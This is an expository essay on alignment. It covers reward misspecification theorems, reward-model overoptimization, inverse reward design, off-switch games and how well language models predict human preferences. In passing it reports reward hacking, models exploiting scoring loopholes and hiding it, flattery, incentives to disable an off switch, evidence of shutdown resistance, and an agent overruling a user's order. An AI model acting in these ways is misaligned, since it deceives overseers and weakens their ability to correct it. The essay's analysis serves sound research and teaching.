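Overweighting a by half moves 19 units of the budget but reduces the value people get by only 2%. Leaving b out reduces it by 29%. A system that optimises for a alone therefore does worse than splitting the budget at random, which would give 13.3 on average.

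Small errors in the weights do little harm here because, near the best split, a unit of a is worth about as much as a unit of b. But at the edge, if the last unit is moved from b to a, people lose 1 point and gain only 0.05.

If a and b are the amounts that go to Ana and Ben, the same figures apply to an error in comparing two people. Overrating Ana's gains by half hardly changes the total gain, although Ben gets 38% less. That should reassure a designer who can't settle how Ana's units compare with Ben's, provided that what is being shared can be divided. If there is only one airline seat to give, an error large enough to reverse the ranking of Ana's and Ben's gains gives it to the wrong person.

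The objective in the last row of the table includes both things and overrates a by only 1%. But it gives the hundredth unit of a the same value as the first, so the system spends everything on a. A designer can therefore list everything people care about, get the weights almost right and still do as much harm as if she had left something out.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this. They consider objectives that rise with every attribute people care about and may be wrong only about the trade-offs. If the possible outcomes are bounded, then for any outcome where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, at least one of these objectives leads the system to an outcome no better than that one. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's system counts both the number of meals served and customer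 satisfaction, but the system still sacrifices satisfaction completely. They prove that such objectives exist but don't show that training is likely to produce them. Still, a designer makes this mistake just by awarding a fixed number of points per item.

### When leaving something out is certain to hurt

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for conditions under which every incomplete objective does harm. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level. People's utility and resource use both rise continuously with each attribute, and resource use has a fixed limit. The system's objective leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each one it includes. The system optimizes this objective until its score reaches or approaches the highest possible value.

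Their first theorem is that if this process settles on an outcome, that outcome has every omitted attribute at its lowest level. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher. The theorem holds for any optimisation method.

The lowest level of an attribute may be harmless, so the second theorem needs a further condition, called compactness. For any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction must eventually lead to an outcome that is either unaffordable or worse than that level. (Strictly, the affordable outcomes at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set.) Under this condition, the system eventually pushes utility down to any given level, however low, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without it, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete objective.

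The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example that makes the last proviso easy to see. People value happiness x and beauty y at x + y, and the cost limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best outcome has 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.6. Suppose the objective includes only happiness. If beauty can't fall below 0, the system ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If beauty can fall to -10, happiness rises only to 4.32 and the total drops to -5.7. If beauty can fall to -100, happiness barely rises further and the total drops to about -96. The system makes these trades because the objective includes the small gain in happiness but not the loss of beauty.

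The example also shows where the theorem stops being useful. With beauty at 0 or above, a system that starts from 2 of each raises the total from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off with the incomplete objective than without the system. If it starts from 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. As Neth points out, compactness also fails for any utility function with a lower bound, so the theorem doesn't cover the budget example, where utility can't go below 0. Sometimes the best outcome includes none of the omitted attribute. If people value x + 2y, subject to x + y ≤ 5 with neither negative, a system that maximizes only y puts everything into y, which is what people would want.

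Neth proposes a condition that I think designers could more easily check against a real case.

It requires that some omitted attribute is above its lowest level today, and that every achievable outcome with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present. Optimising completely then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the budget example, no outcome without b is worth more than 10. Leaving b out of the specified values therefore does harm if people start with 30 of each (worth 11.0) and helps if they start with 20 of each (worth 8.9). A designer can ask users directly whether any achievable amount of the other attributes would make up for losing the omitted one entirely.

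All these results concern where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate what happens along the way with a content recommender. People value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, or 20 in total. A company that optimises only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure, ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, or 14.1 in total. In their simulation, total utility rose at first and then fell, so the objective would have seemed to work well in an early check.

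### Optimising a reward model too hard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and tracked the gold model's score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

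One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The gold score then followed

gold score = d(α - βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how fast the reward model's errors take over. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at up to 60,000.

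For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to grow as answers become less like those it learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Some answers then score highly partly because of noise, so only half the apparent gain from picking high scorers is real, but true quality still rises.

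Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

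These were GPT-3 models, but later work found similar patterns with newer ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They model the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

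gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the permitted divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on divergence, the gain is at most 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million, so a thousand times more data raises the maximum by 38%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

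Both gold-model experiments leave out the gap between what people's labels reward and what they want, an error that matters a great deal in practice. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour, just as a perfect model of thumbs-up ratings would have rewarded GPT-4o's flattery. The curves therefore probably understate how soon optimisation starts to hurt real users.

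### High accuracy and a large loss

Testing a reward model on held-back comparisons is weak protection against serious harm, as Cross and colleagues show with a system that sets two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. Suppose the system's objective matches these values exactly except that it scores the crash at 1. The objective scores three of the four settings correctly, but the system chooses the crash because it has the highest score. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so an objective could score 99.9% of them correctly and still lead the system to choose a crash.

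Fluri and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward function with a low training error can still lead to large losses. Average error weights each mistake by how often it comes up in the test data, but optimisation favours the mistakes that score highest.

Cross and colleagues concede that their worst objectives are contrived, and that most natural objectives that pass a strict test would be good. The crash objective depends on its single error being in the worst possible place. But a capable system can go wrong without a contrived objective if the scoring has ordinary loopholes. Neth cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) as evidence that language models exploit such loopholes in coding and problem-solving tasks, and hide that they are doing so.

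### Reward functions written by experts

Writing the objective by hand avoids errors in interpreting people's choices, but experts make other mistakes when they do it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study in which experts designed reward functions. They typically judged how good each action was in each situation, relative to the others. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over time, so a reward function based on sensible individual judgements can still specify the wrong task.

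Suppose an engineer writes a reward function for an airline's rebooking agent. A polite message earns 1 point. Rebooking the passenger earns 5 and ends the conversation. Rebooking is indeed better than a polite message, but the agent can collect points for messages first. With a discount rate of γ per step, one message followed by rebooking is worth

1 + 5γ,

compared with 5 for rebooking at once. At γ = 0.7 this comes to 4.5, so the agent rebooks immediately. At γ = 0.9 it comes to 5.5, so the agent sends a message, faces the same choice again and never rebooks anyone.

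An engineer who tested the reward function only at 0.7 would think it was fine. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. In computational experiments, they confirmed that a reward function can be overfitted to a particular learning algorithm and its settings, and they found signs of this in the experts' work. The experts catch their mistakes by trial and error, but this also tunes the reward function to the conditions of the trial.

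### Treating the written objective as evidence

One way to limit the damage is to make the system leave unchanged anything its objective omits. In the budget example, suppose people start with 30 of a, 30 of b and 40 unspent. A system whose objective includes only a, but which has to keep b at 30, raises a to 70, and people get 13.8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction, with a suitable objective for the included attributes, every gain in the objective is a gain for people. It is difficult to specify what the system should leave unchanged, because the designer would already have listed those things if she had thought of them.

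They also suggest changing the objective regularly so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. Neth objects that this would require a designer to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and a designer who could do that wouldn't need an incomplete objective.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the system treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind. The key assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, is that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment.

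Suppose a delivery robot's reward function doesn't mention water. The robot can drive through a flooded street or take a detour that loses 2 points. Before taking the reward function into account, its software assigns a 50% chance to water being harmless and a 50% chance to it doing 10 points of damage. If the training environment was dry, the robot would have behaved the same there with or without a penalty for water. The designer's omission of the penalty is therefore no evidence that water is harmless, and the probabilities don't change. Driving through would lose 5 points on average, so the robot takes the detour.

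Now suppose the training environment had flooded streets. If the designer chose between the two reward functions by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, then

P(no penalty, if water is harmless) = 1/(1 + exp(-2)) ≈ 0.88

P(no penalty, if water does damage) = 1/(1 + exp(8)) ≈ 0.0003.

The probability that water is harmless rises to 99.96%, and the robot drives through it. A system that took the reward function literally would drive through the water in both cases.

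Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximate versions of this calculation to plan cautiously in new environments, and their results suggest that it can reduce side effects and reward hacking. The approach suits objectives that are wrong only in situations the designer never considered. It is less suited to the errors that Booth and colleagues found in experts' reasoning about rewards. A reward function built on such an error may fail in the training environment too, and the calculation would then treat the error as evidence of what the designer wanted.

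### The off-switch game

A simpler safeguard is to let the system pursue its imperfect objective and stop it when things get worse. Neth considers this plausible but points out that it works only if people notice the decline, which may be slow or have other causes, and the system lets them stop it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) asks when a system would have a reason to allow this. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or defer to a person, who then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever the person wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose the action is worth +4 to her with probability 0.6 and -5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

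0.6 × 4 - 0.4 × 5 = 0.4.

A faultless person would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If she makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 4 - 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.52.

| Robot's choice | 60% chance of +4 | Certain of +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.4 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | 2.4 | 4 |
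| Defer to a person who errs a fifth of the time | 1.52 | 3.2 |

The uncertain robot gains from deferring even to a fallible person, as long as her error rate is below about 45%. The certain robot gains nothing by deferring to someone who never errs, and it loses 0.8 by deferring to a fallible person. Its incentive to stop her from using the switch comes entirely from its certainty.

The robot also loses its incentive to defer well before it is certain. If the person errs a fifth of the time, the robot does better by acting alone once it puts the chance of +4 above 83%. Acting alone is also the right choice for the person if the robot's confidence is justified, but the robot may be confident and wrong.

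### When the prior is wrong

The designer supplies the robot's initial probabilities, or prior, so her errors can reappear there. Suppose her prior gives a 95% chance of +4 when the true chance is 60%. Under that prior, acting has an expected value of 3.55 and deferring to the fallible person has 2.99, so the robot acts. Under the true probability, acting is worth 0.4 on average and deferring is worth 1.52.

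*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) makes this objection about robots that receive orders. If no set of preferences in the robot's model would make an order the best one, the robot will disobey it even the first time. For example, a rebooking agent's model might cover price and arrival time but not who is travelling together. A passenger asks for a later and more expensive flight because her daughter is on it. No weighting of price and time explains the request, so the agent treats it as a mistake and books the earlier flight, overruling the one person who could have corrected the omission in its model. Carey (2018) raised the same objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

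A designer can use a broader prior, which makes it more likely that the system can explain a reasonable order, but the system then needs more evidence before it is useful. She can also have the system obey an order it can't explain, treating the order as a sign that its model is incomplete. *Should Robots be Obedient?* finds that a robot that acts on the single most likely set of preferences behaves the same whether or not its model is right about how rational the person is. Such a robot can still err if its model leaves out an attribute the person cares about.

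A system with a bad prior still seems no worse in this case than one with a fixed objective, since a robot certain of +4 would also have acted and earned 0.4. This is a good reason to prefer uncertainty to a fixed objective. It doesn't justify relying on the off switch, because the system is least likely to defer when the designer has been most overconfident.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also drops the game's original assumptions about beliefs and human error, which it calls typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do under any others. The robot's behavior depends on only five statistics, so a designer who could estimate them would know whether such a robot would defer.

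*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a system can have a reason to disable the switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation. Suppose the robot has read a long technical log and puts the chance of +4 at 90%, which makes acting worth 3.1. The person hasn't read it and puts the chance at 50%, which makes the action worth -0.5 to her, so she would switch the robot off and deferring would yield nothing. They could agree that the robot will ask only when the log favors acting and that she will always say yes, but then she would no longer be checking the robot's judgment.

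Current language models don't carry out these calculations explicitly, so the game is a better guide to what a designer should aim for than to how a chatbot will behave. Neth notes some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting systems to accept shutdown is arguably easier than writing a good objective for every situation.

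The game also assumes that the person holding the switch is the one whose preferences count. But an airline's employee may hold the switch while a passenger is affected by the decision. If cancelling her unused return ticket is worth +4 to the airline and -5 to her, an employee who never misjudges the airline's interests will approve the cancellation every time.

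## Can language models predict preferences better than designers do?

Large language models learn from more writing about what people want than any designer could read. If a model predicts people's preferences well, a designer may not need to write those preferences down. She could use the model to predict which outcome people would prefer and build a system that pursues that outcome. This works only if the predictions are accurate and the system acts on them.

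### Barnett's argument

In the 2010s, many people who worried about AI expected designers to give a powerful system an explicit goal, which it would pursue literally. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, illustrated this with stories. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a genie who is asked to get someone's mother away from a burning building and throws her out of it.

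Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more hopeful. Designers need a function that rates how good any outcome is, and a system that merely understands human values might not provide one, since it might lie about them or keep quiet. Barnett read MIRI's older writings as treating the building of this function as a hard problem in its own right, largely because human values are complex. But GPT-4 gives sensible answers to ethical questions, in words that anyone can check. He therefore expected designers could soon use a model's answers as a value function about as good as an average person's judgement.

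Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he accepted that making a system care is a separate problem. Looking back on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* a year later, he put more weight on behaviour, arguing that language models usually do what the user meant, whereas the broom and the genie did only what they were told. This seems right about everyday requests, and it saves designers a good deal of work, such as specifying in advance that the mother should come out alive.

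### Where the two sides part

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, since 1996, that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a person would give a thumbs-up. He thinks getting the same values into a system's preferences is much harder. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he explains that the complexity of human values matters because it affects what a designer would have to make the system want.

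Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking otherwise, and much of the exchange was about who had said what. The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both think that a superintelligence would understand human values and that understanding them is different from pursuing them. Soares also accepted that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people's moral judgements, but the two sides disagree about how much this helps.

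One disagreement is about how much of the problem a value function would solve. Soares estimated that choosing a goal worth optimising for was less than a fifth of the problem, and thought most of the difficulty lay in getting a powerful system to pursue any chosen goal. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked for concrete ways that good language understanding would make a superintelligence easier to control. One commenter suggested making systems reason in text that people can read. A critic said that "ring a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

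Barnett and Soares also disagree about whether human-level judgement is good enough. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more. Soares replied that the hard part is finding concepts that remain good when a system optimises for them strongly, and that a model can answer dilemmas as well as an ordinary person without having such concepts. The experiments on overoptimised reward models support Soares here, because a model that predicts ordinary judgements well can still be wrong about the unusual outcomes that score highest. Barnett could answer that a designer can ask the model about an unusual outcome before the system acts. This would catch a flooded room, but not an outcome that people wrongly think is good, because the model would make the same mistake as the people it learned from.

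The remaining disagreement is about what a model's behaviour shows about its motives. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Another granted that current models care about our preferences in some sense, but doubted that this would survive much stronger optimisation. A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, points out that training on human writing gives models concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early, although a system can know what these words mean without being motivated by them.

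I think Barnett is right that designers no longer need to write out common sense, and that his critics are right that this doesn't make a system safe to optimise hard. But both sides assumed that a model judges about as well as an average person, which is too vague for a designer. An airline's chatbot may correctly predict that people dislike delays but not whether a particular passenger would prefer a refund or a later flight.

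### A thousand simulated people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested whether a language model can predict how particular people will answer questions. They recruited 1,052 Americans chosen to resemble the US population, and an AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life and opinions. The researchers gave the model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person would. The participants and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

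The simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers, when guessing at random would have matched 27%. People repeated 81.25% of their own answers, so Park and colleagues report a normalised accuracy of

68.85/81.25 ≈ 0.85.

Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and those given a paragraph that person had written about themselves scored 0.70.

The 0.85 is relative to how often people repeat their own answers, and an ideal predictor can be right more often than that. If people's leanings are fixed, such a predictor would match between 81% and 90% of their answers, so the simulations reached between 76% and 85% of the best possible accuracy. The survey includes questions about facts as well as preferences, and the model could infer some facts from the interviews. For example, it could infer from an interview with a full-time student that she probably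 had no supervisor at work. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews included an explicit answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

A revised version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Given only the interviews, the model matched 69.4% of people's answers, about half a point more than the original simulations, though the two versions may not have scored the same questions. Adding people's answers to other surveys raised accuracy by about three points, more than switching to the newer model did. Shorter interviews would have been nearly as good, since removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

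The revised version also shows where extra information stops helping.

| | Simple guess | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | The person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 27% | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| Error on personality traits (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Error in economic games (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The simple guess is a random answer for the survey and the average of all participants for the other two rows. The random-answer figure comes from the original version, and the other survey figures come from a comparison of 200 participants.

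In the games, people made choices with real money, such as how much of a sum to share with someone else. None of the simulations in the table did much better or worse than guessing the average, and knowing more about the person didn't help. The simulations' choices were also closer than real players' choices to the ones that earned the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. A designer who models users from what they say about themselves may therefore predict their opinions well but their behaviour poorly.

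### Digital twins

A digital twin here is a simulation of a specific person, built from data about that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins given rich data about each person had an average accuracy of 0.748. Twins given only demographic data scored 0.746, and the difference was not statistically significant. Random answers scored 0.629.

These scores look respectable because wrong predictions earn partial credit. Accuracy is one minus the distance between the predicted answer and the real one, measured as a share of the scale. If real answers were spread evenly across the scale, always guessing the midpoint would score 0.75.

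The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers is more informative than accuracy, and it averaged only 0.197. Suppose one passenger rates the importance of legroom at 4 out of 10 and another rates it at 8. A twin that answers 6 for both is off by a fifth of the scale each time, for an accuracy of 0.8, but the airline can't use those answers to decide which passenger should get the extra legroom. Rich data did raise the correlation above that of the demographic twins.

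The interviews most likely helped so much more in the General Social Survey because they covered many of the same themes as the survey, while the twins were tested on questions unlike those in their data. The economic games were also unlike the interviews, and the extra information didn't help there either. A model given a user's past answers will probably predict her answers to similar questions fairly well, but designers more often want to know how she will react to something new.

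### Averages, variety and groups

Models do better when they predict how groups will answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a purpose-built simulation with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which received a few examples. It measures error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted and real distributions to match. If 60% of a group agree with a statement and the model predicts 56%, the distance is 0.04.

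Opus 5.5 and the purpose-built simulation both had an average distance of 0.061 on opinion surveys. On a set of new questions, Opus 5.5 had an average distance of 0.033, compared with 0.047 for the simulation. Both were therefore usually within a few percentage points, which would be good enough for many design decisions.

Part of this accuracy comes from the fact that groups often answer alike. On another set of held-back questions, the purpose-built simulation had a distance of 0.045. Assuming that every group answered as its whole country did gave 0.056, and a statistical model based on demographics gave 0.051. The simulation therefore improved on one national figure by about one percentage point. Its advantage was clearer in predicting which way groups differed, where it was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for Opus 5.5 and 76.8% for the demographic model. (An answer that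 predicted no difference counted as half right.)

A model can predict people well on average and still understate how much they differ. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, answers from simulations that knew only people's demographics had 70% of the standard deviation of people's real answers. The simulations' attitudes also followed their ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 in real people. Simulated conservatives, for example, held conservative views more consistently than real ones do. Adding interviews and surveys reduced both errors, raising the variation to 87% and lowering the correlation to 0.38.

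The demographic simulations also agreed more often with a simulation given no information about the person (75%) than with the person (61%). Simulations given interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the no-information simulation (64%). So a designer who describes her user to a chatbot as "a 45-year-old woman who travels for work" and asks what the user wants will mostly get an answer about people in general.

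Simulations also exaggerate the effects of experiments. Across five social science experiments, the demographic simulations overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the best-informed ones by 4.9. They ranked the effects in roughly the right order. If a company tested two versions of an apology on simulated passengers, it might see a large difference in their reactions even if real passengers would react almost identically to both.

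Models predict some groups' answers less accurately than others'. When predictions used only demographics, accuracy on the General Social Survey differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups, and by 6.9 points between levels of education. Using interviews and surveys cut these gaps to 5.2 and 2.7 points. The consistency of people's answers also differed by 5.2 points across ideologies, which may account for much of the remaining ideological gap. However, the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. All the participants were Americans who answered in English, so these figures probably understate how much a model's accuracy would vary among users around the world.

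### Which design will users prefer?

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, tested language models on predictions that designers need. They took 29 studies in which organisations had shown people alternative designs, such as app screens, layouts and notifications, and asked which they preferred. The studies included 2,073 participants and 78 choices. The researchers gave the same images and questions to GPT-4.1 and to GPT-5.2, a later model that reasons before it answers.

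Simulated and real users had the same favourite design in 53% of the choices with GPT-4.1 and in 65% with GPT-5.2. Guessing would be right half the time with two designs and a third of the time with three. GPT-4.1's simulated users picked about 2.6 different designs per choice on average, so even its 53% is probably somewhat better than chance, but not by enough to replace asking people.

Seventy-eight choices are too few to support Kuric and colleagues' conclusion that the newer model was no better, which they based on the lack of statistically significant differences. If we treat the two sets of predictions as independent, the 12-point improvement has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the newer model could be no better or much better.

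Accuracy depended more on how the researchers prompted the model than on which model they used. When GPT-4.1 received a summary of the whole audience and wrote answers for 20 people at a time, it spread the answers too evenly across the designs. On a scale where 0 means that everyone picks the same design and 1 means that all designs are equally popular, its simulated users averaged 0.93 and real users 0.86. When it simulated people one at a time, the average fell to 0.28, because nearly everyone picked the same design. The predicted distribution then differed significantly from the real one in 91% of choices, compared with 44% for the group method. Adding details about people's age, personality and experience to the audience summary made almost no difference.

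The reasons the models gave were also often poor. They included praise for the visibility of buttons that were identical in every design. Unlike real users' feedback, the models' responses never expressed dislike of all the options and didn't include complaints about unfamiliar words. This is a serious gap because designers can use such complaints to find what to fix.

All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which hosted the studies on its platform and sells tests with real users, so the company has an interest in this result. But their figures are more relevant to designers than results from political surveys, because the organisations had run the tests for their own products.

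### Underlying values and surface features

A model may also predict a user's choices correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to be family medicine specialists. An assistant that recommends more family doctors has found a real pattern but missed her reason for choosing them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models make this mistake.

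In the first phase of the test, the model is given 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers one combination of a value and a surface feature to another. For example, she might always pick an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. In the second phase, the model has to predict her choice with the styles swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm writes informally and the tool that promotes justice writes formally. If it predicts that she will pick the tool that avoids harm, it has generalised from the value, and if it predicts that she will pick the formal one, it has generalised from the style.

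Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value in 30% of trials on average. Every model scored below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate was higher for some values, reaching 51% for tradition.

This result is easy to overstate, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly. A user who always chose harm avoidance with formal language may have cared about the formal language. No number of such examples can shift the odds between the two explanations, and the rate was almost the same after 5 examples (31%) as after 40 (30%). The benchmark therefore measures models' default predictions about people when no evidence separates a value from a style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and that a perfect overlap between values and features is a worst case.

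In follow-up experiments, explicitly telling the models to generalise from the value raised the rate only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. The models did well when they were told which values the options represented, so their difficulty seems to be working out which value lies behind a set of choices.

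People might also find it difficult to infer a user's value from examples. Participants who were told which value a user held predicted that she would choose the matching option in 91% of trials, but this doesn't show how well they would have inferred the value from the examples. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so the result may not hold for 2026 models.

### Models compared with designers

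The studies above compare models with simple statistics, other models or people's own consistency. To compare models with designers, researchers would have to ask both to predict the same users' choices. The 29 design studies would have suited this well if the designers had written down their guesses before seeing the results. *HumanAgencyBench* came fairly close when it found that OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average rating more than individual crowdworkers did, but the workers were giving their own opinions rather than predicting other people's.

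Indirect evidence suggests that people and models have similar trouble predicting an individual's preferences. Couples predicted each other's tastes about as well as someone who always named the most popular answer, and digital twins given rich data about a person were about as accurate as those given only demographics. Models are probably better than designers at predicting groups, because a designer tends to project her own tastes and current models can come within a few percentage points of survey results. But a designer with access to users can ask a sample of them instead.

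A designer who trusts an answer because several models give it may be relying on a mistake the models share. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average. If each model had followed the value in 30% of trials and answered independently, they would have agreed about 58% of the time. Even models from different developers agreed 72% of the time.

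## Can designers specify something other than preferences?

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that satisfying users' preferences is the wrong goal for an AI system, even if its designer could predict those preferences perfectly. They dispute four views that they together call preferentism: that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. They think a system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on.

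Suppose a school (the operator) buys a maths tutoring assistant from an AI company (the designer) for pupils such as Maya (a user). The night before homework is due, Maya and most of her classmates would rather have the answers than an explanation. If the company trains the assistant on pupils' choices between replies, the assistant will probably end up doing their homework.

### What a preference leaves out

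A preference only ranks two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the ranking can represent what someone is disposed to choose, what she likes, or what she judges best all things considered. Maya may choose the answers even though she judges that the explanation would be better for her.

None of the three includes Maya's reasons, which a designer needs to predict what she will want in a new situation. If she picks a worked solution over a hint twenty times, she may want to study the method or to finish quickly. Both reasons lead to the same choice on homework, but only the first would make her want more practice before an exam. The *Deep Value Benchmark* gave language models examples with the same ambiguity, and the models mostly generalised from the surface feature.

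Asking Maya for her reasons would often settle the matter, which seems to be the critics' best practical point. But a pupil may tell the school's software that she wants to study the method, even if she doesn't, because that answer sounds respectable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate values, such as honesty or health, then weighs these values against each other where she can, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. A designer with such a model of Maya could work out that she will want something different once the deadline has passed, because only the weight she gives to speed has changed.

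Preferences also change over time. If Maya gets used to receiving answers, she may want them more next year, but satisfying that stronger preference would not show that the assistant had served her well. One remedy is to aim for what she would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this deals with changes that come from learning. It doesn't help when people drift into a habit or deliberately take up a new way of life, because neither their earlier nor their later preferences are better informed.

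### Values that resist a common scale

People sometimes have no ranking of their options for a preference model to learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. As with the pyramids and the panda, she may be unable to rank the two or call them equal.

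Suppose a woman is choosing between staying in a country with more freedom and moving to one with more security, and she prefers neither. If the two options were exactly equal to her, an extra £10 a month in the second country would make her want to move, but it probably wouldn't. A single utility number for each option can't represent her attitude, because raising one of two equal numbers always breaks the tie, but separate scores for freedom and security can. For example, staying might score 9 for freedom and 2 for security, moving 2 and 9, and moving with the extra money 2 and 9.1. Moving with the money then beats moving without it, but neither beats staying on both scores.

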